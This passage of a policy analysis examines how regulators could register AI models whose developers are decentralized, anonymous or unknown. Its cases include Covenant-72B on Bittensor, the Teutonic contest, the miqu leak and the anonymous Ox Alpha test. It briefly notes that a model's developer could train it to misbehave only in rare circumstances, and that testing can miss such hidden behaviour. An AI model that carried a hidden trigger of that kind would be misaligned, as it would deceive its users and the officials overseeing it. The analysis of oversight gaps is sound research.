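Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the start of enforcement and describes new channels for companies that build on a model to file complaints and for whistleblowers who work with its provider to submit reports.

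*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's escalating powers. The Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. Because of this fixed amount, even a volunteer organiser with no income can be fined, though the Commission promises to be proportionate.

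The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for AI providers, has a commercial interest in the rule. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

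All of these powers are directed at a provider, and the Commission cannot hold a dialogue without one it can contact. It can fine a foreign developer that ignores its letters but may be unable to collect the money. Italy faced a similar difficulty in its dispute with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that said the law did not apply to it. Tracing an unknown developer would also take staff, and Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small. A report by Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

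### When a company that uses the model becomes its provider

A developer outside the EU may supply a model to a company that is also outside the EU, which then builds it into a product and sells the product in Europe. The Commission treats the model as having entered the EU market with the product. The original developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including any use of the model in products intended for Europe. If it has, the provider is instead the company selling the product, which the Commission can reach more easily.

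A collective could use this rule to pass on its duties by forbidding European use in its licence. The licence would then probably not count as open source, because the Commission accepts very few restrictions on use. The company launching a product in Europe would have to produce technical documentation and a summary of the training content for a model it had not trained. It has an address and money to pay a fine, but it may not know what data the collective used. It would need to get the records from the collective before the launch, or choose a different model.

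Companies that modify a model face lighter rules. In the Commission's view, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If they don't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. Their documentation need only cover their changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case they take on all the duties for such models, including notification. The guidelines do not limit the duties of a company that merely builds an excluded model into a product.

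The legal basis for shifting the duties to that company is also uncertain. Under Article 3(3), a provider must have developed the model or had it developed. The company did neither, so the Court of Justice might reject the Commission's reading.

The rule also applies only if the original developer has excluded the EU. A developer who publishes weights and says nothing about Europe remains the provider, even if nobody knows who that developer is. A European company that builds a product on an anonymous developer's model is responsible for the product, but the duty to notify the Commission of the model stays with the developer, whom the Commission cannot identify. The Commission could extend the rule to cover unknown developers, which would give it a company to contact whenever such a model appeared in a commercial product. But the company would often lack the training records, and people who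 downloaded the weights for their own use would be unaffected.

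## Covenant-72B, a model trained by whoever chose to join

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters that strangers helped to train over the internet. Training began on 12 September 2025 and participants needed nobody's approval, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from the run's organiser, Covenant AI. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results and describes the run as the largest collaborative one to date. If open participation leaves nobody to register a model, the problem should appear in this case.

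The participants joined through Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI work. Bittensor keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It divides its activity into subnets, each with its own task and rules, and Covenant AI ran the training on Subnet 3.

### How a training round worked

Each participant, or peer, kept a full copy of the model on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Training ran for roughly 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, which amounts to three months of continuous computing.

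A peer began each round by training its copy of the model alone for 30 steps on text the system had assigned to it, which took 20 minutes. It then subtracted its new weights from the old ones to get its update, the change it would contribute to the shared model.

At full precision, an update to 72 billion weights takes up about 290 gigabytes, far too much to send over an ordinary connection every 20 minutes. The peer therefore divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for a number's value and 12 bits for its position. This cut each block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a reduction of just over 146 times, and the whole update to about 2 gigabytes. The peer stored the rest and added 95% of it to its next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

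The peer uploaded the compressed update to its own storage account at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A validator, a participant that stakes tokens and judges the others' work, then scored the updates with software called Gauntlet. Gauntlet applies an update to the model and measures how far the prediction error falls on a small sample of text. To save time, it tests only some of the peers in each round and keeps a running ranking. It gives a peer a negative score if the update helps more on other text than on the text assigned to that peer, because the peer may have copied someone else's work.

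The validator selected at most 20 updates a round. Every peer downloaded them and applied their average:

new weights = old weights − α × (average of the selected updates)

where α sets the size of the step. All the peers then held the same model again, and the next round began. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens and released in 2023, scored 65.6%, but did better on several other tests. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

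### Twenty peers or seventy contributors

Clark's newsletter reported about 20 distinct peers, while Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported more than 70 contributors. Clark's figure fits a single round, while Unchained's covers the whole run. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. Some peers left and others replaced them, so at least 70 different identities contributed to the model.

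Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity on Bittensor can pass from one person to another. But one person could also have held several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 people. Nobody checked who the participants were. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of the network, quotes the network's founding document as saying that participants "can exist globally and anonymously".

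The participants were probably not hobbyists. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that eight B200 chips cost about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and concludes that almost no one could join. Unchained's description of "commodity hardware" is misleading, since only the internet connections were ordinary.

### What changes when the organiser approves the participants

Two earlier runs were whitelisted, meaning only approved participants could contribute. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight chips. Its announcement lists several of the organisations that supplied computers, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Consilience, a project of the startup Nous Research, has 40 billion parameters, and its first run used 1.2 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%,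 INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience scored 24.2%.

An organiser that approves its participants can list them for an authority and make them promise to keep records. Covenant AI could do neither for most of its peers. But neither New York's disclosure statement nor the European notification requires a list of everyone who lent a computer. For those two filings, the lack of a whitelist matters only if the organiser loses control of the training or can no longer establish the facts it has to report.

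### Who could have registered the model

Covenant AI is the obvious candidate. Lidin and colleagues, most of whom worked there, chose the model's design and its training text, mainly web pages from a public dataset. They also changed the plan during the run. When fewer peers took part than expected, they held the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, constant for 13,500 steps to extend training. When progress later stalled, they cut α from 1 to 0.65.

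Their choice of data mattered most near the end of training. For the last 14.2 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the total, they switched to a selected mixture that included instructions, computer code and mathematics. The MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, which took the model past LLaMA-2-70B. They then trained a chat version without the peers on another 14.8 billion tokens, and published the weights of both versions under an open-source licence.

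This is what a coordinator does, and in the European Commission's example of a model built by a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. Covenant AI also earned income from its subnets, so it would have trouble arguing that it released the model outside any commercial activity. A registry would still have to establish what Covenant AI legally is. Covenant AI's progress report calls it "a community" but also advertises jobs. If Covenant AI turned out to have no legal form, officials could write to its founder, Sam Dare, or to the other named authors.

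The number of tokens is the main fact that Covenant AI could not supply exactly. Peers sent back only updates, and a peer with faster code could process more text than the organisers had planned. The organisers therefore estimated the total, and anyone can roughly reproduce their estimate. A peer on the standard settings processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each of a round's 30 steps, or 11.8 million tokens a round. With an average of 16.9 peers over 6,190 rounds, this comes to 1.23 trillion. The published figure is 1.1 trillion, about 11% lower, and Covenant AI says it corrects for failed uploads. The difference is well within the 30% error that the Commission permits.

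Counting rejected work makes a larger difference. The total would be about 44% higher if it included the training by all active peers, an average of 24.4, and each had done its full share. Covenant AI could give an authority both figures.

Validators are weaker candidates for registering the model. The validator with the largest stake kept the official copies of the model and ran Gauntlet to decide whose updates went in. Its operator therefore knew which identities had contributed and how useful each had been. An independent validator might share the coordinator's role because it selects contributions. In this run, however, Covenant AI wrote the rules that the validator applied and, according to its report, fixed the validator's crashes. A regulator would gain little by treating Covenant AI and the validator as separate filers.

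The peers knew their own hardware and the text they had received. They chose when to join and could improve their own code, but did not choose the model or the data. A peer whose updates the validator accepted in every round would have contributed about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of even the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

The people who control Bittensor's software could change the rules under which everyone earned tokens. One of them, Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, had a closer connection to the run because he co-wrote *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced the scoring method Gauntlet and tested it on a model of 1.2 billion parameters. But he would not have learned from that work what text Covenant AI had chosen or how many tokens of text the peers had processed.

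Ordinary TAO holders knew even less. They could influence which subnets earned money, because buying or selling a subnet's own token affects its rewards, but this is closer to investing in a company than to developing its product. The case against Ooki DAO, a crypto project, raised the separate question of whether token holders can be liable anyway.

### The dispute over who controls Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare says that the network's promise to have no single controller "is a lie". Three people approve its software upgrades, and Dare accused Steeves of effectively controlling that group and changing the network whenever he wished. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets, removed its power to moderate its own discussion channels, shut down its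 subnet infrastructure and sold tokens to put pressure on it. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours.

Steeves responded the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he could not suspend rewards and had no more privileges than any other TAO holder. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because, he said, the subnets were not running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the upgrade group.

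In both accounts, Steeves's sales affected what Covenant AI's subnets earned. The accounts differ on whether he was acting as an ordinary investor or as the person in charge.

Bittensor's own documents support part of Dare's case. Its *Governance* confirms that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the body behind the network, control all privileged operations, and that token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Its developer documentation adds that any two keys are enough to authorize these operations, and calls this a "centralized model". When Steeves stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive, he conceded that the network was not yet fully decentralized, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*.

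None of this proves that Steeves controls the other two keyholders. The evidence for that comes from Tao Papers, a website that published material from whistleblowers on the day Covenant AI left. According to Unchained, the site claims that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other signatories approved them within minutes. These are still allegations, but if they are accurate, the other signatories are unlikely to have reviewed the upgrades independently.

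Bittensor's supporters have a different complaint, about how Covenant AI left. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* asks whether the departure was principled or a "rug pull", the crypto term for founders cashing out and abandoning a project. The same outlet's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* accuses Covenant AI of dumping $10 million of tokens on the community as it left.

Reforms have since begun, though slowly. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a mechanism for committed token holders to take over a subnet from its owner, and a new governance system promised for the summer of 2026. Bittensor's documentation says this system was not yet running in June, and that its review stage will add no check on the three keyholders until the reviewing groups have members.

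The dispute matters less for registering Covenant-72B than for stopping a future run. If Dare is right, an authority trying to cut off payment for a training run could approach three keyholders, though perhaps only one whose decision mattered. The keyholders would still be poorly placed to register the model, because controlling the payments did not give them the facts about it. Covenant AI still had those facts after it left the network.

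### A successor whose participants chose their own data

Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within four days under the name Teutonic, according to TAO Daily, even though Dare still held the subnet's owner key. The new design gives participants much more freedom. According to *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' description of the model on Hugging Face, each participant took the current best model, called the "king", and tried to improve it with any data, hardware and method they liked. Software then compared the two models on the same passages of text, and the challenger replaced the king if its predictions were better by a set margin.

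The contest ran for 70 days, from 2 June to 10 August 2026, and included 2,163 duels and 203 changes of king. The organisers judged the 191st king to be the best. That model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B's score.

A registry would have more trouble with Teutonic-I than with Covenant-72B, even though the description of Teutonic-I names four authors, including Steeves. They designed the contest, set the model's architecture and paid for improvements, so they could plausibly count as having had the model developed. But they did not choose the training data and may not know how much was used. The description says the global configuration used 12 datasets but does not identify them.

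The model has 8.6 billion parameters, so it passed the Commission's 10²³ FLOP threshold if it trained on more than about 1.9 trillion tokens. To find out, the authors would have to collect figures from the participants behind as many as 191 successive kings. The computing power used in the roughly 1,960 failed challenges might also count. The organisers could have required a token count with every entry, but they could not easily have checked it.

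### How far these runs are from the legal thresholds

For Covenant-72B, the standard estimate gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Including the rejected work would raise this to as much as 6.9 × 10²³. Either figure is above 10²³, so the Commission would treat the model as general-purpose. The lower figure is about 1/21 of the European notification threshold of 10²⁵ and about 1/210 of the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's law. If Covenant AI is the provider, it has only the reduced duties of an open-source developer and no duty to notify.

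Later runs have been larger in other respects, but none seems to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest distributed training run over the open internet, which is true by parameter count, at 100 billion. It trained for about two days, on 48 chips in five American data centres, before the organisers stopped it to save money. Outsiders could not join, so a registry could treat it like any other company's model.

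Pluralis-8B is a better example of volunteers at work. *Agora*, a July 2026 paper on the system behind it, describes a 40-day run that used 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics chips, and a few machines run by the operators.

| Run | Who could join | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
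| Consilience, first run | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | Organisers only | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Teutonic-I | Anyone | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

Pluralis-8B was trained on far more machines than Covenant-72B had peers, but it used about a twentieth of the compute and falls below every threshold in the two laws. Cheap participation requires a different technique, in which each machine holds only part of the model. Cruz says this could let someone join with a single chip costing $1.25 an hour. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further, proposing a design in which no participant ever has the complete weights. Nobody could publish the model alone, and people would have to use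 it through the network, which would give an authority more reason to look for whoever operates the network.

A larger Teutonic run is also planned. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, posted by greyAll on Hugging Face, describes a still untrained starting model with 110 billion parameters. The model uses only about 7.3 billion of them on each token, so training it would take about 230 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

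### When a run might cross the thresholds

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) found that the largest completed decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier models was growing about 5-fold a year.

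If Covenant-72B is the starting point, the time to a threshold is

years = ln(threshold ÷ 4.8 × 10²³) ÷ ln(annual growth)

| Threshold | Increase needed | At 20 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU notification) | 21 times | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (New York and California) | 210 times | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The faster dates already look doubtful. If training compute grows 20-fold a year, someone should have trained a model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, nine times the compute of Covenant-72B. No published run appears to come close. One large project could put growth back on the trend, but the slower column seems safer for planning.

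Epoch AI also asked how large such networks could become. A 100-day training run at the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's largest networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. Even a network at the bottom of the range could cross the European threshold, but only one well above the bottom could reach New York's.

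Epoch AI suggests that the current growth rate could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, growth would reach Epoch's own ceiling of a 5,000-fold increase in less than three years.

Money may limit such runs more than technology does. At Cruz's $50 an hour, the active peers' chips for Covenant-72B would have cost about $2.7 million over three months. On the same terms, a run at the European threshold would cost about $55 million, and one at New York's about $550 million. Participants who expect payment in TAO will supply that much computing power only if they trust the token to hold its value, and it fell quickly during the April dispute.

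A decentralized model that reached a compute threshold would probably be less capable than a company's model trained with the same compute, because training is less efficient when many machines work separately between exchanges of updates. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 sites would need six times the compute to match a centralized run. The threshold would therefore tend to overstate the decentralized model's risk.

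Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit the scale of models that regulation can affect, at least where enforcement depends on training in large data centres. A registration duty depends instead on having someone to file. A run organised like Covenant-72B would still have someone to file at 10²⁵ FLOP, with the records to make a reasonable estimate of the training compute. If participants in a contest like Teutonic's produced a model with that much compute, the Commission could write to the organisers, but they might not know that the model had crossed the threshold.

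## Model weights published under a pseudonym

Covenant-72B's organisers put their names on their paper, but someone can publish model weights without giving their name. Officials then cannot tell from the upload whether that person trained the model, altered it or took it from its owner.

In late January 2024 an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The prompt format given on its page was the one used for models from Mistral, a French AI company. People guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines). Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee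 of one of its customers had leaked the model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch apparently did not ask for its removal, and only commented under the upload that the poster "might consider attribution".

Until Mensch spoke, the upload could have come about in any of four ways:

| How a model appears | Example | Who could file |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests its own model under a code name | Ox Alpha, 2026 | The company |
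| Someone leaks a company's model | miqu, 2024 | The company, but not the leaker |
| Someone modifies another developer's model | A converted copy of miqu, 2024 | The original developer, or the modifier for the changes alone |
| An unknown developer trains a new model | Kokoro 82M | Only the unknown developer |

### Companies that test under a code name

Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to models from many companies. It was free and had no named developer. Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026) reports that it processed more than 5 trillion tokens in a day at its peak. Six days after the model appeared, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, confirmed that the model was its own and promised to publish the weights that night, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat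 DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. TechNode reports that the published model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active.

Anonymous public tests of AI models have become common. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 lists several from 2026 in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). HappyHorse topped a ranking of video models before Alibaba claimed it. Xiaomi later claimed Hunter Alpha, and Ant Group claimed Elephant Alpha. Teams at OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have also run such tests.

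A company in this position has every fact a registry needs and hides its name only from the public. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets a developer withhold its name from users. But OpenRouter promises to bind these developers by contract, so it presumably knows who they are.

Registering a model does not necessarily end a test conducted under a pseudonym. A company can notify the European Commission privately, although the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for confidential information. New York's disclosure statement would not reveal who made the model either, since it covers only the developer. The state's transparency report is a bigger obstacle because it would publicly link the model to the developer's website on the day of release.

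Ox Alpha was probably too small to require notification. With 18 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 93 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Less than 1 trillion tokens would have taken it past the 10²³ FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model, so the lighter EU duties very likely applied if Z.ai was supplying it in the EU. While the weights remained private, Z.ai could not use the open-source exemption and would have needed a representative in the EU. Before Z.ai came forward, The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* noted that data protection law requires European customers to have a contract with a named processor, which they could not sign with an anonymous company.

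A company that releases a model under a code name is probably already a provider, even though Article 3(3) requires release under its "own name or trademark". The company chose the code name and used it to present the model to customers, and the opposite reading would let any provider escape the Act by leaving its name off. The same reasoning would apply to a person who publishes under a stable pseudonym.

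Outsiders sometimes work out who made a model. CTGT, a research firm, sent Ox Alpha eleven short pieces of text, including Thai, Arabic and emoji, and counted the tokens in each. The Next Web reported that all eleven counts matched those of Z.ai's GLM-5 models and that Ox Alpha returned the same unusual error message. CTGT published its findings two days before Z.ai's announcement. But some developers wrongly took Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model before Xiaomi claimed it.

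An unclaimed model also attracts false claims. Netcraft counted 80 new web domains using the name during the six days, and Z.ai could not have objected to them without revealing itself. On Hugging Face, *ox-alpha* (2026), a page signed by a company called Era Logic, offered weights that it linked to the OpenRouter model. The page described about 800 billion parameters at 1.58 bits each, which would take up about 158 gigabytes, but the files totalled 100 gigabytes. Neither the size nor the format matches the model that Z.ai released. A registry that let people claim unclaimed models would therefore need to require proof, such as training records that only the developer could have.

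### Leaked models

Mistral could have registered miqu, but the person who leaked it worked for a Mistral customer and was unlikely to know what data or compute went into the model, so they could not have registered it honestly.

A leak should be the easiest of the four cases, because the duties in New York and the EU both begin while a company is still developing its model. A model large enough to register should already be on file when someone leaks it, and a registry that held an identifying record of the weights could recognise the copy. Mensch described the leaked copy of miqu as watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark to identify it.

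Miqu appeared before the European duties took effect, but it shows how those duties would divide responsibility between Meta and Mistral. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the Commission's one-third rule for modified models, Mistral would be the provider of the new model if it retrained Llama 2 on more than about 670 billion tokens. Mistral has not said how many tokens it used.

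Some supposed leaks may not contain a working model. In *numbat* (2026), an account called burner22 offered 7.72 terabytes of files as an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters, or about 4.4 bits per parameter, which fits the compressed format the uploader described. The uploader also pointed out that "numbat" appeared as a code name in an earlier leak of Anthropic's source code, and that the files were consistent with one another. But anyone who had read that leak could have borrowed the name, and anyone with enough storage could fill consistent files with random numbers. There may therefore be nothing to register, though if the files are genuine, only Anthropic could register the model.

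### Modified models

Soon after miqu appeared, a user known as 152334H posted a version converted back to a less compressed format. This took no training, so under the Commission's guidelines the user would not become a provider. Ordinary modifications would also fall far short of the guidelines' compute threshold. For example, training miqu further on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a 20,000th of what Meta used to train Llama 2. The original developer is still responsible for registering the original model, and usually nobody has to register the changes.

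This is probably the most common of the four situations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Models from users with no affiliation accounted for 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 39% in 2025, while the share of companies' models fell from about 70% to 37%. These figures show what share of downloads a registry would miss if it dealt only with companies, but they do not measure pseudonymity, because many unaffiliated users publish under their real names. The paper also describes a growing layer of groups that compress, adapt or repackage other people's models. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models.

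It is hard to tell a modified model from a new one because an uploader can remove the parent model's name from the page. The duties then depend on whether officials can work out where the weights came from.

### Original models by unknown developers

Kokoro 82M turns text into speech in eight languages. OpenRouter's *hexgrad* (2026) credits it only to the handle hexgrad, whose Hugging Face profile lists no organisation. Only hexgrad could supply the full training record, but no current law would require one. A model with 82 million parameters would need about 200 trillion training tokens to reach even 10²³ FLOP, and a model that only reads text aloud is unlikely to count as general-purpose at any size.

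Larger models cost much more. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed for the 200 contributors, a training run costs:

| Training compute | Threshold | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU general-purpose model | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU notification | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | New York and California | $140 million |

These figures leave out staff and failed experiments. Hu and Rong observe that governments have long relied on such costs to confine training to identifiable companies, but argue that this assumption is eroding. It still largely holds at the top two thresholds. There appears to be no confirmed case of an unidentified developer training an original model at either level, and anyone who spent $14 million on chips would leave contracts and invoices behind. The assumption has already failed at 10²³ FLOP, because a wealthy hobbyist could pay $140,000. Unknown developers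 are therefore a rare problem for a registry that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, but they would be a more frequent one at McKernon and colleagues' lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for high-risk fields.

Hu and Rong also criticise the European Act's open-source exemption because it presupposes an identifiable provider and does not address pseudonymous developers. The gap is in enforcement, since an individual who meets the definition of a provider owes the same duties under a pseudonym as under a legal name, but the Commission does not know where to contact them.

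### What an entry could hold without a name

Officials could themselves open an entry for an unclaimed model. Without a filer, the entry would be a record of the model rather than a registration, but it could still include much of the content McKernon and colleagues wanted.

| Item | What officials could record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | An exact identifier, calculated from the files | Any conversion of the files changes it |
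| Number of parameters | A count from the files | File labels can be false |
| Parent model | The closest match among known models | The parent may be unpublished |
| Test results | Their own measurements | Tests can miss hidden behaviour |
| Training compute | The uploader's claim or an outside estimate | The weights do not reveal the number of tokens |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single digit produces a different one. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an unclaimed model, a company could compare hashes to check in seconds whether it was running that exact file. This check would miss altered copies, such as the converted version of miqu, which was nearly the same model as the original but would have had a different hash. A registry would therefore also need looser matching methods, such as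 CTGT's token counts or a direct comparison of weights, which usually stay close to the parent model's after light retraining.

Even a parameter count needs checking. A joke release on Hugging Face, *vacuum-16t*, is listed as having 16.5 trillion parameters but contains none. The site calculates the count from the dimensions written at the start of each file, without reading the data, so it displays whatever number the uploader has declared.

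Tests are more informative, and officials can run them without the developer's help. Before any developer had claimed Ox Alpha, CTGT compared its answers to politically sensitive and neutral questions. Seven topics, mostly concerning China's leader and domestic politics, accounted for nearly all the censorship it found. Testing has limits, though, because a model's answers can vary. Ox Alpha refused a question about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, then answered it in full when CTGT asked again with identical settings.

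Officials could test the model and message the account that posted the weights, but they could not make anyone answer their questions. They could not fine an unknown person, and they would not hear about safety incidents, security failures or a new version unless the uploader volunteered the information. The registry entry would describe the model as it was on the day officials examined it.

It is also unclear whether an entry without a developer's name should count as registration. McKernon and colleagues want businesses to use only registered models. If an unnamed entry satisfied that rule, developers could avoid their duties by publishing anonymously and leaving officials to register the model. If it did not, businesses would have to avoid every unclaimed model, including harmless ones. Marking such entries as unclaimed, and leaving businesses responsible for what they build on the models,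 would keep the record useful without rewarding the developer.

### Why peer-to-peer copies leave no host to ask

When a model is uploaded to Hugging Face, officials can at least write to the company, which stores the files and controls the account. A peer-to-peer network has no equivalent company. The software splits a file into pieces, and anyone who has downloaded some of them can pass them on. A link to the file contains its hash instead of a server address, so it works from any website as long as somebody is sharing the file. The people sharing it may never have had contact with the developer, so asking them to register the model would be pointless.

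Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises torrent links for models copied from Hugging Face and promises that nobody can ever take them down. This is exaggerated for now. The site accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face, and one of its trending models, a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek release, appeared to have only one person sharing it. If that person stopped and Hugging Face removed its copy, the link would no longer work. A popular model with thousands of copies would be much harder to take down.

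Users can also get around a removal without a peer-to-peer network. After payment processors pressed the model-sharing site Civitai to ban models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A file's hash stays the same wherever it is copied, as long as nobody alters the file, so the hash is the most durable part of a registry entry that doesn't name the developer.

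### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law requiring everyone who publishes a large model to identify themselves would face a constitutional challenge. The challenge would combine two lines of cases, one on anonymous publication and the other on computer code.

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Westerville, Ohio, against a proposed school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for omitting the name and address that state law required on campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned the fine 7–2. It held that freedom of speech includes an author's decision to remain anonymous, and that a state may restrict anonymous political speech only through a narrow rule that serves an overriding interest.

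The case on code began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government treated encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which covered posting it online. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, two votes to one, and found the licensing rules to be an unlawful restraint on publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place. *Bernstein* is therefore weaker authority than people often suppose. Two other appeals courts have since accepted that code is speech, though one also allowed the state to regulate what the code does when it runs.

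Model weights are not much like Bernstein's program or McIntyre's leaflet, which weakens the argument that publishing weights is speech and that speakers may withhold their names. The 1999 Bernstein panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it left open the status of code that only machines can read. Researchers do study weights, but most people download them to run them. McIntyre's neighbours could judge her leaflet's argument against the tax without knowing who wrote it, whereas someone who downloads a model can't see what data went into it or whether its developer trained it to misbehave in rare circumstances.

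Supporters of registration can also reply that the developer would give its name to a regulator, not the public. *McIntyre* offers some support for this reply, because the Court called the reports that campaigns file on their spending a far smaller intrusion than having to sign every leaflet, even though those reports are public. A confidential filing would intrude even less, because it would not expose a developer to an angry employer or online harassment. Avoiding these is among the better reasons for using a pseudonym.

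In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The state had promised to keep the names private but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 donor forms online. It also collected the forms from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start an investigation. The ruling concerned freedom of association, but by the same reasoning, a government that promised to keep developers' names private would still have to show why it needed a name from everyone it asked.

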